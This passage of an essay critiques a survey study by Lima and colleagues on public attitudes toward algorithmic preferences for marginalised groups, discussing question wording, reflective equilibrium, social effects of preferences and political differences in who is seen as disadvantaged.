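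The wording may have mattered more, because participants read that the algorithm "was found to be prioritizing" certain groups, which sounds like the discovery of a fault. In the description, nobody had chosen or defended the preference. The ratings may therefore be better evidence of how people judge accidental preferences, like those in language models, than of how they judge a policy that a university has announced and explained. The description also didn't name the groups or give the size of the preference. When the researchers asked which groups were marginalised, 82% of participants mentioned racial minorities and 16% mentioned people on low incomes, so participants were not all judging the same policy.

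Surveys cannot establish what justice requires. In 1958 Gallup found that 4% of Americans approved of marriage between Black and white people, and this did not make such marriages wrong. Opinion is more relevant to reflective equilibrium, which Kasy and Abebe use against the usual fairness tests. Lima and colleagues' results suggest that many people would also reject the alternative, even in the mild form of a preference between people with similar qualifications. But reflective equilibrium relies on judgements people hold after considering the arguments, and nobody gave these participants an argument for the preference. A fair test would let them hear from both Carl and the people the preference helps.

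Public attitudes also affect what a preference achieves. If colleagues think someone got a job unfairly, they may treat that person as less able, and the preference could then reinforce the stereotype it was meant to weaken. Voters can also end a preference, as they did in California.

Some of the disagreement may be about facts. Liberals named more groups as marginalised than conservatives did, and Lima and colleagues think this explains why liberals were more favourable to preferences. That is plausible, but their evidence shows only that both attitudes vary with politics, not that one causes the other. If they are right, evidence about who is disadvantaged, and by how much, could narrow the dispute. It would not settle the dispute, because two people can agree that a group is badly off and still disagree about whether an employer should consider that when choosing between Ben and Carl.
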